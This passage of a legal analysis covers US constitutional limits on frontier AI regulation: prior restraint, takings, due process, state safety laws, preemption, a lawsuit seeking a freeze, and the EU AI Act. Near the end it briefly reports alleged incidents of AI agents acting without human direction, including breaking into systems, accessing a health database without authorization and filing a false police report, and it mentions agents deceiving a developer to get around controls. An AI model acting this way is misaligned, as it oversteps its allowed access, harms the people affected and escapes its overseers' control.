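In TikTok v. Garland, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It used no more than intermediate scrutiny because the law depended on who controlled TikTok, and the company could not avoid it by changing its videos. The government's main reason, keeping data on 170 million users away from China, was also unrelated to the videos' content. The Court accepted that the law singled out one company because few others held so much data and were so exposed to a foreign adversary.

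The government also feared that China would secretly change what Americans saw. This justification was legally riskier because it arguably concerned content. The justices did not rely on it, since they thought Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone. They also deferred to Congress's prediction that China might demand the data, although the government had not shown that China had done so.

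*TikTok* therefore helps a government that can justify its approval rule without referring to the content of a model's output, as it could for a rule on protecting weights from foreign spies. The decision's deference to the government's predictions would also help if the rule is meant to prevent a kind of disaster that has not happened yet.

But the justices stressed that their holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. An American developer has no foreign owner who could be required to sell it, and Congress itself, rather than an agency, made the decision about TikTok. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content-neutral, and he complained that the Court had only two weeks to consider the case.

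### Is approval defensible?

Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably uphold an approval system, even if the First Amendment protects models. They want the law to set clear standards, require prompt decisions, provide for court review and put the burden on the government. If judges considered the rules content-neutral, the government would need only an important interest. Preventing an AI catastrophe should qualify, since courts have accepted saving energy and making highways safer as important interests.

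Mark and Scher think an approval system could still pass if judges applied strict scrutiny instead, but they acknowledge that laws rarely survive it and that a court might not accept speculative AI risks as a compelling interest. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in resolving disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. They suggest basing the tests on developers' own safety frameworks, which would help show that the rules are narrow.

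*Holder* is a weaker precedent than some suggest. The law in that case banned help given to, or coordinated with, designated terrorist groups, but people could still speak and write independently. A developer that publishes a model offers it to everyone, and almost all users will be law-abiding. The government would have to show that the model gives the few dangerous users substantial help they could not easily get elsewhere.

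Mark and Scher also call preventing bioweapon instructions "more akin to banning conduct than banning speech", but they concede elsewhere that such instructions would still be speech. They are more convincing about the side effects of training. They cite research in which training a model to write insecure code also led it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, and they note that safety training can shift a model's political slant. A developer could argue that training a model to pass a mandatory test changes its lawful answers along with its dangerous ones.

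Their conclusion still seems right for an approval system limited to a short list of serious dangers. Judges have been fairly tolerant of limits on code that does something harmful, as in *Corley*, and two federal trial judges have refused to block limits on sharing files for printing guns. The government can also cite a real harm, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. But this is a prediction about questions the Supreme Court has never answered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team describes the analysis, now titled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), as a starting point.

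### Secret research

Mark and Scher are much less confident about a law that would classify AI research. A scientific paper is clearly speech, so there is no need to argue over whether code or machine output qualifies. The government can keep its own secrets and bind its employees and contractors to secrecy by agreement, but forbidding a university researcher to publish her own discovery is a classic prior restraint.

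The only American model is the Atomic Energy Act. It treats information about designing nuclear weapons as "restricted data" from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen with no government help. Lawyers call such information "born secret." Mark and Scher offer the Act as a workable administrative precedent but warn that its constitutionality is unsettled.

The Act's long survival is poor evidence that it is constitutional, because the government rarely enforces its secrecy rules in court. A prosecutor who charges someone with revealing a secret may have to confirm the secret at trial. In 2008, the government used the espionage laws, not the Act, to charge Ben-Ami Kadish with passing nuclear secrets to Israel. *Progressive* is the only case in which a court directly considered how the First Amendment applies to born-secret information, and the secret became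 public anyway.

The comparison is also technically weak. Restricted data concerns weapons and nuclear material, which most scientists can avoid. A better training method might improve medical software, translation and a hacking tool, so a classification law would cover much of an ordinary academic field. Nuclear secrecy is also easier to rely on because anyone who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce, whereas using a new training method may require only rented chips.

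Secrecy can work without a law. In 1940 physicists in America withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, chose heavy water instead and never obtained enough. Leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons, so a classification law would mostly affect universities and companies that publish, which have the strongest First Amendment claims. A ban on publishing "advances in AI" would almost certainly be struck down, but a narrow ban on a paper that gave instructions for a specific attack might survive if the government had evidence of the danger.

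### An approval scheme in outline

If Congress required approval before a developer released any model above a compute threshold, these features could help the law survive even if courts treated models as speech.

| Feature | Objection it answers |
|---|---|
| A closed list of dangers, each with a published test and pass mark | Officials could refuse any model they dislike, as in *Bernstein* |
| A ban on considering a model's political or social opinions | Approval could become censorship |
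| A decision within 30 days, or the developer may release | Delay can suppress speech as well as a refusal can |
| After a refusal, the agency has five days to go to court and must prove the danger there | A speaker should not have to prove a right to speak, under *Freedman* |
| A court ruling within another 30 days | A temporary restraint could last indefinitely |
| Extra safeguards or limited access before any refusal | The rule restricts more than it needs to |
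| No approval for papers or source code | The law would censor science |

Suppose a developer applies on March 1 to publish the weights of a new model. The agency tests whether people with basic training in biology get further toward making a dangerous virus with the model than with a search engine, and finds that they do, by more than the published limit. It also finds that users could easily remove any safeguards, and refuses the application on March 31. The agency files in court by April 5, and the judge must rule by May 5. The longest possible delay is 65 days, about a fifth of the useful life of a model that stays current for ten months.

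Each safeguard has a drawback. An understaffed agency could miss its deadline and have to allow a dangerous model to be released, so the law would also need to provide for an emergency order. A judge would have 30 days to understand a disputed biology experiment, and Gorsuch's complaint about *TikTok* suggests that even the Supreme Court dislikes working that quickly. If the agency relied on classified evidence, the developer might not be able to respond to it.

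The scheme would be easier to defend for published weights than for API access. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them, so a judge can see why the government must act beforehand. A developer can switch off an API within minutes, so under strict scrutiny it could argue that an order to suspend access after a problem appears would protect the public while restricting less speech. The government would reply that an attacker may need only a day of access to obtain instructions or break into a network. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would not have to choose the least restrictive method, as *TikTok* confirms.

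The FRONTIER Act would have the government act after a problem appears, but the bill's emergency power has only some of these safeguards. The Commerce secretary could issue a provisional order without going to court, and the bill provides court review only for final orders. If judges treated the model as speech, the emergency power would be the part of the bill most likely to conflict with *Freedman*.

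## Trade secrets, fair procedure and equal treatment of rivals

A developer can also challenge a safety condition on grounds other than free speech, by arguing that the condition takes its property, that officials acted without a fair hearing, or that they treated it worse than its rivals.

The property argument relies on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The clause also binds the states. It doesn't forbid a taking, so courts usually won't block the law if the owner can sue for payment.

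When officials physically seize property, they must nearly always pay. When they only regulate its use, courts decide whether payment is due by weighing three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. New York had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower of more than 50 stories above the terminal. The owner lost, partly because it could keep running the station as before.

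### Safety data that rivals could use

Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency before selling them. It submitted health, safety and environmental data that had cost more than $23.6 million to produce. The agency could publish some of the data. It could also rely on the data when a competitor applied to register a similar product, so the competitor did not have to pay to repeat the tests.

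In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property under the Takings Clause if state law treats it as property. It also found that what Monsanto could reasonably have expected depended on when it submitted the data.

Until 1972 the pesticide statute did not mention disclosure. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy and worked in a long-regulated industry, so it had no takings claim for data from those years. From 1972 to 1978 the statute let companies mark their trade secrets and barred the agency from publishing them. Disclosing data from that period could be a taking, because the government would be breaking an explicit promise.

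In 1978 Congress allowed publication of all health, safety and environmental data but kept manufacturing processes secret. A company with a new active ingredient got ten years of exclusive use of its data. Rivals could use most other data, but for the first fifteen years after it was submitted they had to offer to pay for it. The Court found no taking of data submitted after the 1978 change, since Monsanto knew the terms and got permission to sell in return.

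Congress could adapt this arrangement for AI by letting a small developer use a larger one's expensive safety test in return for paying a share of the cost. The test results would be less useful to a rival than pesticide data, because two AI models differ more than two batches of the same chemical.

### Pesticides, cigarettes and raisins

In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court treated permission to sell as a benefit the government could trade for information. Later courts have been less sure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients in order of weight and let the state publish the lists. The judges disagreed about the reasons, but the lead opinion did not accept that the right to sell a lawful product was a fair exchange for disclosing a valuable recipe.

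The Supreme Court limited *Monsanto* in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal program to support raisin prices required growers to hand over 47 percent of their crop one year. The justices held 8–1 that this was a taking (Morrison 2015). The government argued that growers had accepted the terms by choosing to sell raisins, but Chief Justice Roberts replied that selling produce is not a special government benefit. He distinguished the raisin program from laws that require sellers of hazardous substances to disclose information about the hazards.

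A duty to disclose a model's dangerous abilities should therefore fall under *Monsanto*. A law that required developers to give a tenth of their computing power to a public laboratory before releasing anything would look much more like the raisin program.

The Ninth Circuit preferred *Monsanto* when it upheld Oregon's drug-price law in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025). The law lets Oregon publish a drugmaker's trade secret if the public interest requires it, but the state had never published any of the thousands of claimed secrets in its files. The judges reasoned that drugmakers work in a heavily regulated market and can stay out of Oregon if they value their secrets more than their sales there. The judge who dissented on free speech agreed that the trade-secret claim failed.

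The drugmakers' petition to the Supreme Court also asks whether companies in "highly regulated" industries "categorically lack" protected expectations in their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog. PhRMA (2026), the industry's trade group, argues in its petition that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would rule out such takings claims entirely. The opinion is more careful than that, because the court rejected a challenge that covered every possible disclosure and said that expectations vary with the secret. Frontier AI has a much shorter history of regulation than medicine, so a state defending an AI law could get less help from the Ninth Circuit's reasoning.

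### xAI's claim

xAI made a takings claim against California's training-data law as well as its speech claim. xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) identifies three kinds of secret: where its datasets come from, how large they are, and how it cleans them. Rivals could use this information to copy its models, the company argued, while consumers care only about how well a model works. It called the law both an outright seizure of its secrets and a taking under *Penn Central*.

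Judge Bernal found the claim too abstract. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the complaint conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use." xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe a trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field. Bernal accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, so xAI may do better with specific evidence, which it could ask to file under seal.

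In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) doubts that xAI can show an outright seizure. He knows of no company that has won such a claim over trade secrets, and a developer can disclose that it filters its data without revealing how. The economic loss under *Penn Central* also looks small, since OpenAI and Anthropic have already posted summaries of their training data. The public benefit is less obvious than that of a food label, but Hattingh points out that researchers could use the summaries to look for tampered data or for test questions that a model saw in training.

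xAI's best argument concerns its expectations. It began developing its methods in early 2023, a year before a legislator introduced the bill, and the law covers models released since 2022. A company can't avoid that part by leaving California now. Hattingh answers that nobody in such a new field could reasonably assume that regulation would not follow. That reply is only partly convincing, because *Monsanto* relied on the long regulation of pesticides when it made the same point. On the other hand, California had never promised to keep this information secret, as Congress did for pesticide data in 1972.

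### Test results and weights

Laws that require developers to publish test results are less vulnerable to trade-secret challenges than the training-data law if they allow redactions. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from their public documents. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, calls this a safety valve but notes it may undercut transparency. A law could limit that problem by letting developers keep test methods secret while requiring them to publish the scores, much as the 1978 pesticide rules protected manufacturing processes.

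Model weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, but an inspector who examines them on the developer's own computers doesn't make them public. In 2021 the Supreme Court said that the government may generally make access for health and safety inspections a condition of a permit. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would go further by letting the Energy Department demand a copy of the weights. Unlike a raisin grower who has to hand over part of a crop, the developer would keep its own copy, but it would lose control over who sees the department's.

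Requiring a developer to give the government a copy of its model should be lawful if officials use the copy only for testing. If they gave it to a rival or ran their own service with it, the developer would have a strong claim for payment. That claim would be harder to win if someone stole the copy from a government computer, because courts usually don't treat accidents as takings. Congress could write compensation for theft into the statute, which might also make developers more willing to cooperate.

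### What a 60-day delay would cost

An order to delay or withdraw a model does not give the government any property, and courts have rarely required compensation for orders of that kind. During the Second World War, federal officials closed gold mines so that the miners would mine more useful metals. The Supreme Court denied the owners compensation in 1958. In 1979 it upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that applied even to feathers people already owned. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) it held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

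To apply *Penn Central*, suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $6 billion in profit, spread evenly over the year before newer models replace it, and the government delays the release by 60 days. If rivals keep to their schedules, the developer loses 60 of 365 days of sales, or about $990 million, which is 16 percent of the expected profit. If a general rule delays every rival too, the sales mostly come later instead of disappearing. At 8 percent interest, waiting 60 days for $6 billion costs about $79 million, or just over 1 percent.

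Neither loss is close to what usually counts as a taking. In 2011 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most large compensation claims against the federal government, said it knew of no taking in which the property lost less than half its value. Even if the first two months were twice as profitable as average, the developer that waited alone would lose only a third.

The developer's expectations would depend on when the rule appeared. If Congress passed it before training began, the developer could plan for it. A surprise order after training would be harder to justify. However, a company whose executives had publicly asked for such powers would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen regulation.

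The character of the action would favor the government if the delay was part of a general safety program. It would favor the developer if officials blocked public access to the model for 60 days while using it for their own purposes without paying. Unless officials did something like that, the developer would almost certainly receive no compensation.

### What a developer has to lose before and after approval

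The Due Process Clauses require fair procedure before the government deprives someone of liberty or property, but a benefit that someone merely hopes to receive is not property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor with a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university decided not to rehire him, because nothing had entitled him to a second year.

A developer whose model passed a set of tests would be entitled to approval if an AI statute required officials to approve every model that passed, but not if it let them approve or refuse models as they saw fit. The developer's interest is stronger after approval, because it has customers who depend on the model. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer's license without a prior hearing after a horse failed a drug test, but had to give him a prompt hearing afterwards.

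Mark and Scher consider the due process risk from an approval system negligible, but they advise legislators to define the entitlement and say when it begins. Their assessment seems right for a carefully written statute. Without such a statute, officials are more likely to improvise. The two courts that reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic disagreed about whether the company should have had a chance to respond first. A developer also has more to protect when there is no approval system, because it can keep selling its model without anyone's permission.

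### How much procedure, and when

Courts use the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is due. George Eldridge had lost his federal disability benefits after an exchange of letters and wanted a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed his private interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra procedure in reducing that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of hearings. It ruled against him because the decision depended mostly on medical records and he could get a full hearing later.

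In the 60-day example, a mistaken suspension of 30 days would cost a developer about $490 million, which it might never recover. The risk of a mistake is also high when officials act on one report of a jailbreak. Exchanging evidence for a day could reveal that weaker models do the same thing, as Anthropic said about Fable 5. The government's interest is also strong, because attackers could copy a jailbreak within hours. The balance probably favors at least a short written notice and a day to reply, unless the evidence shows an attack is likely sooner.

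In an emergency, officials may act before holding a hearing. The leading case is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), about a federal law that required inspectors to stop a mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it defined the danger and provided quick review. An operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, and the order expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing near the mine. The Court added that a few mistaken orders would not make the procedure unfair.

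A mistaken emergency order would take longer to correct under the FRONTIER Act than under the mining law, because a developer that asked for a hearing could wait 30 days for a decision. Congress could copy the mining law's five-day deadline, at least for deciding whether the order should stay in force until a full hearing.

### One competitor or all of them

Due process does not normally require individual hearings for a general rule. In *Bi-Metallic v. State Board* (1915), Colorado raised the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing from each owner. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they are protected by their power over those who make it. This exemption does not cover an order to one developer based on facts about its own model.

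A company that officials single out can also bring an equal protection claim as a "class of one." In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village would connect Grace Olech's house to the water supply only if she gave it a 33-foot-wide strip of land, though it had asked other owners for 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue. A plaintiff must show that officials intentionally treated it differently from others in the same position and had no rational basis for doing so.

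Mark and Scher think restrictions on releasing models are unlikely to raise equal protection problems. Developers would seldom win such claims, because no two frontier models are quite alike and courts accept almost any plausible reason for treating developers differently. In 2008 the Supreme Court suggested that a police officer who can't stop every speeding driver may choose which one to stop. Anthropic could have challenged the June export-control order by arguing that other models wrote the same kind of code and stayed on sale. The government would have answered that Fable 5 was more capable overall, which would probably have been enough.

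The Constitution also forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a law that cut off the salaries of three named federal employees whom a House committee considered subversive. But Congress may name a company in a law if the law has a purpose other than punishment. A 2018 law barred federal agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei and from contracting with firms that relied on that equipment. In *Huawei v. United States* (2020), a federal judge in Texas upheld the law because it protected government networks and left Huawei free to sell to private customers. The D.C. Circuit rejected TikTok's attainder claim in 2024.

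The ban applies only to legislatures, so it would not have helped Anthropic against the Commerce Department. If Congress passed a law taking one developer's model off the market, the developer would look for evidence that Congress meant to punish it, such as a sponsor saying the company deserved it. The government would do better to cite test results that justified leaving rivals' models on the market.

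A general rule avoids most of these disputes and, as the 60-day example shows, harms each developer less because its rivals have to wait too. But it may delay harmless models to catch one dangerous one. Congress could instead write one test for every developer and let officials restrict only the models that fail. If only one company's model failed at first, the order would still restrict only that company, but the company could check whether officials had given its rivals the same test.

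## State laws, federal preemption and lawsuits against developers

Three states have used their police power to pass safety laws for frontier developers, starting with California's SB 53. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to the law firm Akerman.

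The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They share most of their wording, including their thresholds.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for the framework and audit |
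| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
| Published documents | Safety framework (large developers) and a report on each new model | Same | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 | Within 72 hours, or 24 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Usually every three months | Same | Same |
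| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

A developer can satisfy much of what all three laws require with one set of documents, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

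New York's law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, could become stricter without another vote because it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator that can write rules and consider further reporting duties.

Illinois goes furthest on verification. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The Act doesn't require the developer to fix the problems the auditor finds, but a developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, so the attorney general could use an unfavorable audit as evidence. The trade group CCIA objected that Illinois has no standards or qualified evaluators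 for such audits. Akerman also considers this a substantial concern, since AI auditors have no widely recognized certification.

All three laws define a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Most other harm counts only if it is catastrophic, by the same measure as in the FRONTIER Act. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), OpenAI would probably not have had to report the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face unless the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A broader definition would be the simplest way to do that.

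### One state's rule in a national market

Courts have long inferred that Congress's power over interstate commerce limits what states may do to that commerce even when Congress has not acted. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

The limit is strictest for laws that discriminate against other states. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a New Jersey ban on trash from other states, because that trash was no more harmful than New Jersey's own. An Illinois law that exempted developers based in Chicago would almost certainly fail for the same reason. None of the three frontier laws favors local companies in this way.

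Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." An Arizona official had ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its fruit in Arizona, so that the crates would carry the state's name, instead of at the company's plant 31 miles away in California. The grower would have had to build a packing shed for about $200,000. The Court ruled against Arizona.

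*National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) is the closest precedent for a state law that in practice affects the whole country. California banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork, and nearly all of it comes from other states. Producers argued that cuts from a single pig go to many states, so they would have to change their farms everywhere, but the Supreme Court ruled against them 5–4.

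All nine justices refused to strike down state laws just because those laws influence what companies do elsewhere, but they disagreed about the *Pike* test. Six wanted to keep it, and five thought the producers had described a substantial burden. One of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, still voted for California because she thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against the welfare of pigs.

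A developer that can release only one version of its model nationwide would make the same argument as the pork producers. That argument would have little chance against the current laws, because publishing a framework or hiring an auditor doesn't change the model. Akerman also expects SB 315 to survive this challenge, partly because developers can comply with the whole Act by meeting an equivalent federal standard. California and New York offer that option only for incident reports.

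A state rule about the model itself would be more vulnerable. If California required every new model to pass a state test, a developer that sells access through an API could block Californians while it waited, though it would lose a large market. A developer that publishes weights could not keep them out of California, so it would have to withhold them from people in Ohio too until the model passed. Under *Ross*, this effect alone would probably not make the law invalid, but a judge would be more likely to find a substantial burden.

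A developer would have its strongest case against a state law that contradicted another state's. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required curved mudguards on trucks when Arkansas required straight ones. The Court found no real safety advantage in the curved mudguards, which Illinois had defended as safer. If one state required developers to keep records of users' requests for safety investigations and another required them to delete those records, a developer running a single national service could not easily comply with both.

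Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that many state AI bills impose costs across the country that far outweigh their local benefits. Both have an interest in the answer because they work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The comparison depends heavily on guesses about how much a law reduces risk. If annual audits cost a dozen developers $2 million each, the total is $24 million a year. The audits would justify that cost by preventing a $1 billion disaster in Illinois only if they lowered its annual probability by at least 2.4 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 10,000 people there and each life is valued at $10 million, a reduction of 0.024 points is enough. A judge can't measure either reduction, and under *Pike* that uncertainty favors the state, because the burden must be *clearly* excessive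 relative to the local benefits.

### Why a president needs a federal law to preempt

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can preempt state law. Congress can write preemption into a statute (express preemption). Courts can also infer it when federal regulation is so complete that it leaves the states no room, as with radiation hazards at nuclear plants (field preemption). Conflict preemption applies when a company can't obey both state and federal law, or when the state law would defeat a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit claiming that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal officials had deliberately let carmakers choose among safety devices.

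All three kinds of preemption need a federal law, which can be a statute or an agency rule made under one. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal laws, not to the enforcement preferences of federal officials. A president's order alone therefore doesn't stop a state from enforcing its AI law, though the president can ask Congress to preempt it.

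*How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism* (Ko and Stroud, 2026) reports that President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, directed agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws and linked federal money, including broadband grants, to states' AI policies. The order did not formally preempt any state law, but it created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override state ones. The commission regulates communication by wire and radio, so it would have trouble finding clear authority over AI developers in its statute.

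The task force faces a similar problem because it has no federal AI statute to enforce. It has to argue that a state law violates the Constitution, for example by burdening interstate commerce or free speech. The department appears not to have sued over any of the three frontier laws.

The order may still have discouraged some legislators. Ko and Stroud report that a Utah bill on AI safety and transparency passed its committee unanimously but failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. An Arizona proposal to label misleading synthetic media, which they had helped discuss, also stalled after the order. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that left out the funding threats and promised to respect traditional state powers, but didn't withdraw the order. This evidence is only suggestive, because bills stall for many reasons and Illinois passed SB 315 almost unanimously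 five months after the order.

### Colorado repeals its law

In April 2026 xAI challenged Colorado's SB 24-205, which required AI developers to take care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination." The statute's definition of that term excluded efforts to increase diversity or remedy past discrimination. xAI called the definition contradictory and political and argued that the law would make developers take sides on a contested question. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.

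Colorado then repealed the law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one, SB 26-189, effective January 1, 2027. The repeal probably had other causes besides the lawsuit. Akerman notes that Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about the original law from the start, that industry pressure had been growing, and that a legislative group was already considering changes.

The episode is a poor guide to how SB 315 would fare. A rule against discrimination affects what a model says about people and who gets a job or a loan, whereas the frontier laws concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. SB 315 also has the support of Illinois's governor, OpenAI and Anthropic.

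### Preemption in Congress

Congress has repeatedly considered preempting state AI laws but has not passed a general preemption statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws from a budget bill.

More recent proposals would pair preemption with a federal standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI suggested in June 2026 that Congress write the three states' requirements into federal law and then preempt the states, a plan OpenAI calls "reverse federalism." The draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released around the same time, closely follows the same three laws, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes preemption as a sensitive issue. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the draft would add a system of independent auditors under federal supervision.

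Preemption without a federal standard could be harder to defend in court. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to legalize sports betting. It held that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures, though it may regulate companies and people directly. A statute that only barred states from regulating AI would invite the same objection. Congress could probably avoid it by giving developers a federal right to operate free of certain state rules, as it did for airlines in setting fares.

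No preemption bill looks likely to pass before this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but Londoño (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that President Trump can veto what they pass. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, he argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces the patchwork of state laws. Many Democrats would rather have a federal minimum that states can exceed. A compromise could preempt only state rules about catastrophic risk, but the three states would then give up existing laws for a federal one that a later Congress might weaken.

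### Injunctions without a new statute

Courts can use laws much older than AI to order a company to change its behavior. One example is public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. In the early 1900s Georgia sued two copper companies in Tennessee whose sulfur fumes were killing its forests. The Supreme Court ruled for Georgia in 1907, and in 1915 it limited how much sulfur one of the companies could release and appointed a Vanderbilt University chemist to inspect the plant.

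Courts disagree about whether nuisance also covers the sale of a lawful product. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, saying nuisance law did not cover the company's marketing and sale of opioids.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A plaintiff can use it to enforce many other laws, since breaking one of them is an unlawful practice. Judges can order a company to stop the practice or return money, but they can't award damages.

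On November 12, 2026, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under this law in San Francisco. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and the development of superintelligence, according to *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

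In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits rely partly on the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly." They also rely on incidents in which AI agents allegedly acted without human direction, including the July break-in, unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The incidents are better evidence for this lawsuit because the warnings show that the companies foresaw danger, and it isn't illegal to predict that a product may cause a disaster.

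The plaintiffs must first show that they may sue. The activist in the Nike case used the same law, but voters later limited such suits to plaintiffs who have lost money or property, and the nonprofits must meet that requirement. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' group meet it with staff time it had diverted to counter an insurer's policy. The nonprofits could make a similar claim, but time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count.

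They also need a law that the companies broke or a convincing theory of unfairness. Hacking is illegal, but computer crime laws usually require intent, and it is unclear whose intent matters when an AI agent acts on its own. SB 53 offers limited help because it mostly requires disclosure and doesn't forbid training dangerous models. The companies may argue that California chose disclosure over a ban, and courts reject unfairness claims against conduct that the legislature has permitted. But SB 53 adds to developers' other legal duties without replacing them, so complying with it should not be a complete defense.

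The biggest obstacle is probably the scope of the requested freeze. California judges can decline to issue an injunction under this law if it would require them to settle complex economic policy, as a freeze on frontier AI would. A judge would have to define a "new model," supervise research at five companies, and decide when to end the freeze. The order would bind only the defendants, so other developers could continue their work. An order against releasing models would also raise the prior-restraint problem.

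The plaintiffs would have a better chance of winning a narrow order, such as one requiring a company whose agents had broken into other computers to isolate those agents during tests. California's attorney general would have an even better chance, because he can sue under the same law without showing any loss. He can also seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

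## The legal basis in the European Union, with China as a contrast

The European Union, like Congress, has no general police power. It may use only the powers that its member states have given it by treaty (the principle of conferral), and no treaty gives it power over dangerous technology. It therefore passed the AI Act, its 2024 statute on artificial intelligence, mostly as a market law. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonize national laws to improve the internal market, where goods and services move freely among 27 countries. According to the Act's preamble, in the text from the Council of the European Union, uniform duties will keep differences between national rules from obstructing the movement of AI products within that market.

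### How far the market power reaches

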